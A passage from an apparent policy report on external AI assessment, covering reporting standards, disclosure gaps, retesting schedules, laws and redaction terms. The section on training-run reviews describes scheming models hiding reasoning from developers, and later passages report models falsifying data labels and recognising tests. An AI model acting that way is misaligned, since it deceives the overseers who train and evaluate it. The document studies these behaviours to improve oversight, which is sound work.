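The vague sentence did not reveal that the assistant wrongly refused 6.2% of valid requests, compared with 2.4% for the human agents. This result refuted the claim about protecting customers. The two claims about protecting the retailer's money held up better, though one did better than the other. Two people typing for five days can't show how well the assistant would withstand software that tries thousands of wordings. The directors might still launch the assistant, perhaps with a person reviewing every refusal, but they would know the risks they were accepting.

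### How the reporting standards differ

Several groups have published standards for such reports, with different readers in mind. STREAM is a checklist for developers that publish benchmark results on chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria are meant to let outside experts review the tests. Besides the basic facts, developers should give an example question, describe how well human graders agreed, and state what result would have changed their conclusion. The checklist includes nothing specific on reward hacking or test recognition, perhaps because it covers question sets and not agents.

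*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances of an assessment. An audit card describes the assessors' expertise and background, how they were selected and paid, what access and time they had, and who reviewed their work. It also states the assumptions and limitations behind the conclusions. For technical details, the paper refers assessors to more specialised guides.

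The Canadian AI Safety Institute asks all evaluators, from developers to governments, to disclose at least an evaluation's purpose, method, configuration, limitations and uncertainty, along with any conflicts of interest. It recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. Unlike OpenAI's playbook, its guidance also discusses at length what to withhold and from whom.

Evaluators have seldom adopted forms that they must fill in by hand, so Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, use software that collects published results and flags missing settings, thin documentation and conflicting scores. It also shows whether the developer or an outsider reported each result. Researchers can view the technical details, while policymakers get a plain-language summary. The cards include no grades or pass marks.

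| Standard | Main readers | Most useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook | Decision makers and assessors of frontier models | Agents whose results depend on budget and harness | The assessor's interests and statistical uncertainty |
| STREAM | Outside experts in chemical and biological risk | Checking a developer's benchmark results | Other risks and other kinds of test |
| Audit cards | Anyone deciding how far to trust an assessor | Access, payment and review | Technical detail |
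| Canadian guidance | Evaluators and their various audiences | Deciding what to publish and what to withhold | No detailed checklist |
| Evaluation Cards | Researchers and policymakers | Comparing many published results | Anything evaluators have not published |

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 is mainly about the conditions under which embedded assessors work, but those conditions include openness about methods and terms. In a report on the refund assistant, the technical items could come from the playbook and the last row, on independence, could come from the audit card.

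These standards are voluntary, and nobody routinely checks whether a report meets them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes one attempt to change this. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria that third parties can check.

### How actual reports measure up

Reed and colleagues checked three developers' reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report partly met 16, and none met the other seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation or a concrete result that would have changed its conclusions. The documentation of any single test met fewer criteria than the combined 16. For their best-documented tests, the reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4 at least partly met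 11 of the applicable criteria, and the report on Gemini met five.

The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write STREAM, but they invited the companies to dispute the scores. They chose three of the more detailed reports of the time, so typical reports were probably worse.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, written by developers and outsiders, on how much they disclosed. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average was 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes how the assessors were selected and paid. Thirteen reports gave no information on access or resources. The scores don't measure the quality of the testing.

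The June 2026 survey by Reuel and colleagues is much larger, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper). Of the 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For agents, information on the test plan and its limits was always missing. Benchmark documentation was 10.7% complete at the median.

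For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders provided 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers provided none. But the survey relies on leaderboards, contributed records and output from testing software. A developer may have described a setting in a PDF that the software never read, so the figures probably overstate how much is missing from the public record as a whole.

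The best recent reports are much more informative. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes UK AISI's token limits, the failed check of the safeguards and Apollo's figures on test recognition. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives all three treatments of cheating and opens with a note on its confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's right to review the text.

### What detail costs

Publishing test questions can spoil them, because later models may learn the answers in training. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes keeping some questions private, though it calls the right amount an open question. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the public and private questions to see whether it has learned the public ones. Publishing a single example question carries much less risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons only in general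 terms. As Reed and colleagues note, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan. One example question, with the pathogen's name removed, could have shown them which it was.

A full account of a jailbreak would help attackers, so the Canadian guidance suggests different versions of the report for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. For the refund assistant, the published report could give the number of attacks and how many hours the testers spent, while only the retailer receives the wording of the attack that came closest to working.

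Publishing elicitation methods can expose trade secrets and create security risks. Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer show the full details to an independent body, which then confirms publicly that the methods were sound. Readers still have to trust that body, but this is better than trusting the developer alone.

Writing everything down also takes time, and Staufer and colleagues worry about the burden on small organisations and urgent assessments. Many exercises in the Singapore pilot were so short that filling in a long form could have taken time away from testing. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's risk, and warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage developers to game the results. A small deployer could reasonably skip the example questions and the academic background, but should still report the version, the budget and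 the number of failures, which the assessor has to record anyway.

A second retailer with a different returns policy can't use the first one's failure rate to choose between two assistants, however detailed the report is. One remedy is to run a standard test alongside the specific one. OpenAI asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all the models it reports together. It retested models when it changed its tasks and software. A shared harness may still understate the capabilities of a model that works better with a different one.

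Omitting the test settings would not make results more comparable. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. If the reports include the settings, a reader may be able to trace such a difference to the harness or the number of tokens. If both assessors report results at several token budgets, the reader can compare the scores at a budget both used.

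## When to test again

The assessor's report on the refund assistant covers version 14. Suppose the retailer releases version 15, with shorter instructions, two weeks after launch. Customers are then using an assistant that nobody outside the company has tested, while the report on version 14 is still on the retailer's website. Version 15 may well be as good, but the report is not evidence of that.

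### Why a result expires

The retailer knows about its own updates, but other changes can happen without its knowledge. If its software is set to use the supplier's latest model instead of a fixed version, the supplier can replace the model overnight. Customers' requests also change with the season, and fraudsters keep learning. In January many customers return gifts, so the person asking for a refund often isn't the one whose card paid for the order, and a test based on last summer's messages will include few such cases. Singapore AISI considers monitoring after release essential because a system's behaviour may shift with its integrations, use and environment.

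The results of a capability test may become outdated even if the model stays the same, because people find better ways to use the model. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time capability measurement as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. It recommends that every finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The finding on wrong refunds might read: "Valid only for version 14, text messages, the returns policy of 1 March and a refund limit of $200." Anyone who learns that the limit is now $500 can tell, without asking the assessor, that the finding has lapsed.

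External assessors don't always get to retest a system when an earlier finding lapses. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers can substantially influence the timing of any assessment that uses non-public information, so they can update a system without giving outsiders access to reassess it. Even a willing developer may fail to arrange a retest. In 2026, for example, a configuration fault kept UK AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Missing a retest matters because new versions can differ greatly from old ones, as UK AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview the same year.

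### Fixed dates, triggers and monitoring

There are three basic ways to decide when to look again:

| Schedule | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates, such as once a quarter | A full assessment each time, even if little has changed | Anything that changes between the dates |
| Triggers, such as a new model | Hard to predict, and high for a system that changes often | Changes that nobody notices or reports, and small ones that add up |
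| Continuous monitoring of real use | Software, staff to read the alerts, and protection of customers' data | Failures that leave no trace in the records, and dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet |

Fixed test dates are easy to budget for, but a company that expects the assessor in April can hold back a risky change until May. Testing after trigger events avoids this only if somebody reports the events, and the company under test usually knows of a change first. Monitoring catches unreported changes, but it finds a failure only after a customer has suffered it. It may also miss the failure, because in the logs a customer who gives up after a wrongful refusal looks much like one who accepts a correct refusal.

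*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends combining all three. Assessors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals. New releases and serious incidents would trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as a system's settings and behaviour. The embedded assessments that OpenAI agreed to in 2026 last between six weeks and four months, and will also need an arrangement like this once they end.

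### A list of triggers

OpenAI's framework gives three examples of events that could make its earlier judgment of a model's risk unsafe to rely on: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. A deployer needs a longer and more concrete list. The retailer's could look like this:

| Trigger | Example | First response |
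|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the model | Full assessment |
| New instructions or filters | Staff add "keep the customer happy" | Rerun the stored test cases |
| New tool or wider permissions | The refund limit rises to $500 | Test the claims about payments again |
| New data or rules | The returns period falls from 30 days to 14 | Correct the expected answers, then rerun |
| New users or kinds of input | Customers can send photographs | Write new cases, since the old ones don't cover this |
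| New attack | A trick appears on a forum | Try it, and variations on it, the same day |
| Incident or near miss | A refund reaches the wrong card | Pause refunds, repair the fault and retest |
| Unexplained change in use | Refunds per 1,000 conversations rise by a third | Read a sample of the conversations |
| Six months without a full assessment | None of the above | Full assessment anyway |

The retailer can guard against unannounced model changes by fixing the version in its contract, if the supplier allows this, and by sending the same few dozen requests every day and comparing the answers.

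Small changes can add up. If each of ten updates raises the rate of wrong refunds by 10%, the rate more than doubles, but comparing each version only with the one before would probably miss every increase. The retailer should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed a full assessment.

### Keeping the old test cases

In software, a regression is a fault in something that used to work. Singapore AISI suggests that testing before launch should produce a regression set, a collection of test cases that the deployer can run again later. For the refund assistant, the set would include every failure the assessor found, every incident since launch, and, for each important rule, some cases that the assistant handled correctly.

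For each case, the retailer has to store the customer's message, the order and account balance at the start, the correct outcome, and the version of the returns policy that made it correct. If the returns period falls from 30 days to 14, a refund on day 20 becomes an error, and an assistant that follows the new rule would fail a stored case with the old answer.

After each change, the retailer runs the whole set and compares the results with the old ones case by case. Suppose version 15 fails eight cases that version 14 passed, and passes two that version 14 failed. If the two versions were equally reliable, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. The total is weak evidence of a decline, but the eight conversations are worth reading, and the retailer can repeat all ten cases several times on both versions. If the model that grades the answers has also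 changed, the new grader should regrade version 14's saved answers as well, because a stricter grader could make the assistant seem worse when it hasn't changed.

A regression set gradually becomes a weaker test because the staff who repair the assistant learn what is in it. They may fix the stored case about opened headphones but leave the same fault with opened perfume. The assessor can slow this by keeping part of the set private and regularly adding new cases. The results also can't show how often the assistant fails in use, because the set's old failures and important rules aren't a fair sample of what customers ask.

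### A worked example: testing once a quarter

Suppose the retailer releases a new version every two weeks, and the assessor tests one version per quarter just before its release. The tested version is then in use for two of the quarter's 13 weeks, or about 15% of the time. For the other 11 weeks, customers use versions the assessor has not tested. If the assessor instead spent two weeks testing a version already in use, the retailer would replace it by the time testing ended, so customers would never be using a version that had already been tested.

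Suppose the first untested version contains a fault that makes the assistant wrongly pay 5% of refund requests. If a tenth of its 50,000 monthly conversations are about refunds, the retailer would pay about 635 wrong refunds, worth up to $127,000, before the next quarterly test.

A small rerun before every other release would probably have caught this. It could consist of 200 stored cases and 100 new refund requests, which the assessor writes and the retailer sees only on the day of the test. The new requests alone would reveal a fault affecting 5% of requests more than 99% of the time, and a fault affecting 2%, twice the retailer's limit, 87% of the time.

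If a full assessment takes 80 hours and a rerun takes four, the costs compare as follows:

| Plan | Hours per year | Time in use: fully assessed version | Time in use: version with at least a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment once a quarter | 320 | 15% | 15% |
| The same, plus a rerun of the other 22 versions | 408 | 15% | 100% |
| Full assessment of all 26 versions | 2,080 | 100% | 100% |

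The reruns add about a quarter to the cost, but they can't replace the full assessments. A hundred new requests without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below 3%, three times the limit. The reruns also include no new attacks. A single failure doesn't prove that the assistant has become worse. An assistant that fails on 0.5% of refund requests, half the permitted rate, would fail at least once in 39% of the reruns, or in eight or nine reruns a year. The retailer therefore needs a rule for what to do after a failure, such as testing another 200 new requests before release.

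### Reviewing the training run

The tests described so far are all run on a finished version. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders also examine how a frontier model develops during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves. The paper focuses mainly on scheming.

Apollo argues that a scheming model would need two qualities to pass a final test. It would have to judge well when to misbehave, and avoid doing so visibly while its developer was watching. Its reasoning would also have to be so opaque that the developer couldn't predict how it would act in other situations. A model that lacks either quality is detectable, and an earlier checkpoint may lack one that the final model has. Apollo is "very uncertain" how often scheming is easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify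 testing then. If scheming were undetectable throughout training, neither those tests nor a final test would find it.

Here is an invented example of what a series of checkpoints could show. An assessor gives the same tests to five checkpoints and counts how often the model's written reasoning mentions pleasing its trainers in order to keep its own goals:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (final) |
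|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 1% | 2% | 18% | 5% | 1% |

A test of only the final model would find 1% and probably raise no concern. The series shows that something changed between the second and third checkpoints, and that something else later made the change disappear. The developer may have repaired a faulty training task or trained the model on examples with more innocent-sounding reasoning, or the model may have learned to stop writing such thoughts down. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

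Apollo therefore proposes three levels of review. At the first level, the assessor tests checkpoints without seeing any training data. The developer can run the tests itself and return the transcripts, which Apollo thinks companies could try immediately. Alternatively, the developer can let the assessor query the checkpoints directly and follow up on surprising results.

The second level covers the training data, including the example answers, the tasks, the rules for rewarding the model and records of its attempts. These can show whether the model schemed in training and was rewarded for it, which would be more worrying than the same behaviour in a test. They can also help locate the cause. A single faulty set of examples is probably easier to fix than a slight pressure spread over hundreds of tasks.

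At the third level, the developer keeps a log of what it noticed during training and how it responded. Each response may be reasonable, but a developer that corrects every worrying sign may end up selecting a model that merely shows none of the signs the developer looks for. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is too much.

These reviews can take place while training continues, so Apollo does not expect them to delay a release. Getting them started is harder, because outsiders need access to learn how to do them, and developers are reluctant to give access to people who have not yet learned. Apollo suggests beginning with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Apollo plans to carry out such reviews itself, so it has a stake in the idea. The methods also can't yet be tried on a confirmed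 case of a scheming model, because none exists. And a review of training can't detect problems that arise later, for example when a company gives the model new tools.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws on outside assessment apply to developers of the most capable models, and none sets a testing schedule for a retailer's refund assistant. The European Union's AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that they won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

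The European rules on general-purpose models are further along. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". The chapter applies to developers of models that pose systemic risk and doesn't cover AI systems. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the company can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Few qualified assessors are available, so the second exception could apply quite often.

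The EU has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission has started by requesting information, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

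California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the largest developers must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any". They must also send the state regular summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft that also required annual outside audits, which the final law does not. The audits would have started in 2030, late enough for the new industry of AI auditors to grow.

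New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must state the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, but they may lawfully state that none did. As in California, they must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

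In New York, each large developer must explain in its own safety framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". The developer therefore has considerable control over when a new report is due. The framework also determines which assessments the report summarises, so a report published on time may contain little new testing.

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether a developer complies with its obligations, which is different from testing every new model. A developer could release several models between audits.

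New York may follow with the State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced on 29 July that would require an annual report by an outside verifier with access to the unredacted documents. The verifier would check whether the developer had kept to its framework and whether the redactions were lawful, note where the framework was too vague to judge compliance, and publish a summary within 60 days. From 2029 the developer could choose only verifiers accredited by the state. In July the bill was still in committee.

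| Rule | When a new assessment or report is due | Must an outsider take part? | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Evaluation throughout the model's life | Yes, with two exceptions | Reports to the regulator; public summaries where needed to reduce risk |
| California's SB 53 | Report with each new or substantially modified model, plus regular summaries on internal use | No | Assessment results and any outside involvement |
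| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | No | Assessment results and the extent of outside involvement |
| Illinois's act | Audit every year from 2028 | Yes | Transparency reports and serious safety incidents |

### What developers require of themselves

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies these laws. For models subject to the EU's act, OpenAI will update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it will also decide every six months whether to update the report. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

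The exception for unchanged capabilities doesn't account for changes in users and attackers, although a serious incident would still be grounds for an update. The exception for a coming release could leave customers who stay with the older model relying on an old report. Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations after an update or a possible change in risk, much like the retailer's reruns. Its framework also says the company "may" seek input from outside experts. The framework therefore doesn't require their involvement, but the code still does for the models it covers.

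Other developers have been similarly cautious. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than it promises. Several companies may also have revised their frameworks since.

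Vague wording matters more now that these documents have legal force. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A promise to retest "as appropriate" is hard to break, so a company takes on more legal risk if it commits to exact dates. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair reason not to write a testing schedule into law, but a weaker one for letting a developer leave the schedule out of its own framework, which it can revise whenever the technology changes.

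## What outsiders may see, and who decides

The retailer's directors can read everything the assessor wrote about the refund assistant. Customers, rival shops and consumer groups will see only what the retailer chooses to publish, unless its contract with the assessor already specifies what will be published.

### Degrees of openness

The retailer has roughly six options:

| What the retailer publishes | What an outsider can check |
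|---|---|
| Full data: every test conversation, grade and setting | The grades, the failure rates, and which kinds of request the test left out |
| Full report | Whether the method suits the claims and the conclusions follow from the figures, but not whether the figures are right |
| Report with redactions (passages removed before publication) | The same, for the part of the argument that remains |
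| Summary | Whether the claims have stated conditions and a sensible number of cases behind them |
| Bare verdict, such as "passed" | Who gave it, and how reliable that assessor has been before |
| Nothing | Nothing, and perhaps not even that a test took place |

The assistant wrongly refused 31 of 500 valid requests. With the full data, a consumer group could read those 31 conversations and check whether, for example, most involved customers who write poor English. With the full report, the group would know the number but would have to trust the assessor's count. A summary might mention only "somewhat more refusals than human agents", and a verdict of "passed" on payment security would leave the refusals out.

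Giving outsiders the full data isn't always right, because the test conversations are based on real customers' messages and the attack transcripts would help fraudsters. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends maximum transparency as the default, so whoever wants to withhold something has to give a reason.

### Who may redact, delay or block a report

Companies gave up some of their power over assessors' reports between 2025 and late 2026. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said its terms required assessors to get its approval before publishing pre-release test results. It also had the final say over its own system cards, where many of those results appeared.

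Anthropic described newer terms when it gave a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

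| Arrangement | What the company may remove | Delay or block | What the assessor may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and four companies, early 2026 | Any of its own non-public information | A week's notice of the draft, without a right of approval; a company could withdraw silently before approving its information | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
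| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Any non-public information | No veto | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| OpenAI and Transluce, from December 2026 | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | No results on models that only OpenAI's staff use | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Apollo, for four months from November 2026 | Confidential information, on request, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Nothing based on talks with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

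OpenAI can also ask the assessors in its pilots to delay publication.

The claim that OpenAI held a veto over some of its assessors' results was therefore fair in 2025, but it is too strong for the pilots of November 2026. Transluce has editorial control over its report. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, each covering Apollo's methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess.

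Two of the terms still come close to a veto over part of a report. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it, although Apollo sees some of the gravest risks in internal use. And if an employee tells Apollo something it can't establish any other way, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

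A developer's power to redact can sound narrow and still remove most of the key evidence. Under Anthropic's terms, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which could describe much of the evidence on how fast a company's research is moving.

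Delaying publication is easier to justify for some findings than for others. OpenAI's September principles, as Constantin reports them, would give developers time to fix problems before findings are published. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, attackers must be able to do concrete harm with it in the near term, and it must have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce gives developers advance notice of these vulnerabilities, as security researchers traditionally do. Most problems with a model's behaviour don't meet these criteria and count as behavioural flaws.

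The same distinction applies to the refund assistant. If the assessor finds a wording that sends refunds to the wrong card, publishing it before it is fixed would help thieves, so a delay of two weeks is reasonable. A finding that the assistant refuses too many valid requests is no use to thieves. Delaying it protects only the retailer, while customers who might have complained go on accepting wrong refusals.

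### What a statement of limits is worth

Suppose the retailer removes one page from the assessor's report. The assessor might add, "The missing page lists the wordings we used in our attacks, and none of our conclusions depends on it." Or the assessor might write, "The missing page contains most of the evidence for our conclusion about wrong refunds." The published pages are the same either way, but in the second case a reader has little reason to rely on them without trusting the assessor. If the assessor isn't allowed to write either sentence, readers can't tell which kind of report they have.

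Apollo Research calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". METR puts a summary of redactions at the top of its reports. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, staff member Lucas Sato listed what had been redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, so a reader who trusts METR can treat the report as nearly complete.

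In the summary of its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR says that most of the best evidence is missing, and a table lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore rely on the report as the judgment of people who saw the evidence, but they can't use it to check whether that judgment was sound.

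A limit on testing time can matter as much as a redaction. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra for three days and found that it falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 41% and 51% of Astra's samples also mentioned the possibility of a test. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

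The assessor still has to decide which redactions are worth mentioning. For its exercise with four companies, METR stated that it had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. It acknowledged that this was a subjective judgment, that it had removed several interesting supporting details without a note, and that it had set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. A count, such as "11 passages removed, two of them relevant to our main conclusion", would leave less to the assessor's discretion. The audit card that Staufer and colleagues propose could include this count under its heading for review mechanisms.

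Apollo used its right early in the pilot. In *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complains that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said this could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI called the claim a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

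An outsider can't settle this dispute from the two statements. The full text of the agreement might settle it, and the parties could publish that with little risk, since scope clauses seldom contain trade secrets. Even if it stays unresolved, the dispute is useful because readers will know to check how much of the training Apollo covers if it later publishes a favourable report.

### Conclusions that rest on confidential evidence

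*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that qualified outsiders should privately examine the facts that bear on whether a frontier developer deserves trust, then publish their conclusions. Publication alone cannot settle the question, it argues, because many of these facts are legitimately confidential and interpreting them takes expertise. Anthropic gives a similar reason for admitting evaluators, saying that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

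Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows what an outside reader of the private version can add. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

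METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version of the risk report could not have reached that view as confidently. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing it.

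METR also examines whether a company's own redactions are reasonable, which gives readers an outside opinion on the removal of text they cannot see. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version of another report and tried to mark every conclusion that rests on non-public evidence.

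Brinsa objects that the public got the verdict of METR's October assessment without the evidence. Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

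METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agrees, but its agreement does little to confirm the finding, because the company has itself been arguing that AI research is accelerating and that developers should slow down.

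Buck, a Redwood Research staff member who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report whose conclusion relies on facts that the report doesn't state. He doesn't mean it as a criticism. The term doesn't cover a plain statement of a fact that readers can't check. Readers can accept "The monitor caught 45 of 50 planted attacks" if they believe that the assessor isn't lying. To accept "Based on private facts, the monitoring looks adequate", they must also trust the assessor's judgment, including a standard of adequacy they may not share.

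Confidential review is therefore most defensible when the question is factual and takes little judgment to answer, such as whether the company ran the tests it described. It also helps if a second assessor has seen the same evidence and if the first has published unwelcome findings before. The critics have the better case when one assessor interprets ambiguous evidence, depends on the company for future access, and informs a decision that other people must make. METR's October assessment meets some conditions on each side, since METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public, but the evidence was ambiguous and Parliament has to decide whether to legislate.

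Members of the committee, or a government body such as UK AISI, could have read the full report in a supervised room and said publicly whether they thought METR's conclusions followed. That might have solved the committee's problem without publishing anything further. It would not have satisfied readers who distrust the government too, but the finding would no longer have depended on one organisation's reading.

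Bucknall and colleagues discuss technical alternatives that use cryptography or special hardware. In principle, a secure processor could run an assessor's secret questions on a developer's secret model and release only the score. This could protect both sides' information in an ordinary capability test. It would have helped little in METR's October assessment, where the difficulty was deciding what the evidence meant.

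Assessors also have to decide what to conclude when a company shows them too little. Buck describes a choice between an honest best guess and a bad mark for secrecy. A company with bad results gains by hiding them if the assessor makes a best guess. But a bad mark for secrecy doesn't measure the risk itself, and the company can dismiss it as ignorant. The rating site AI Lab Watch once gave Google a poor mark on security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. An assessor could report both the best guess and the secrecy: "Our best estimate is moderate risk, but the company withheld the records that would confirm it."

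### Why Singapore's organisers did not ask for results

Application testers have mostly accepted less openness about results. The Global AI Assurance Pilot published its participants' methods and difficulties but did not ask for their results, and the sandbox that followed asks for thresholds but not scores.

This probably made it easier to recruit deployers. A hospital that volunteers its summarising tool for testing takes a risk if the score will appear beside its name, especially when competitors that didn't volunteer have no score. Several of the 17 deployers also described their difficulties frankly. The organisers didn't try requiring deployers to publish results, so nobody knows how many would have refused.

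The drawback is that the pilot provides almost no evidence of how well the applications worked, though it provides good evidence of how to test them. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 17 applications met the standard their owners had set, which is the first thing a regulator would want to know when deciding whether such applications need stricter rules.

Deployers could have shared more without revealing which results were theirs. NIST's ARIA pilot published example scores for applications identified only by letters. The Singapore organisers could have collected results in confidence and published totals, such as "4 of 15 accuracy tests missed their threshold". Totals would have concealed Changi General Hospital's identity, but letters would not, because its colonoscopy tool was the only one among the 17 applications. Organisers who publish only totals should also report how many participants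 declined to contribute, since those with bad scores have the most reason to decline.

### Assessments that nobody hears about

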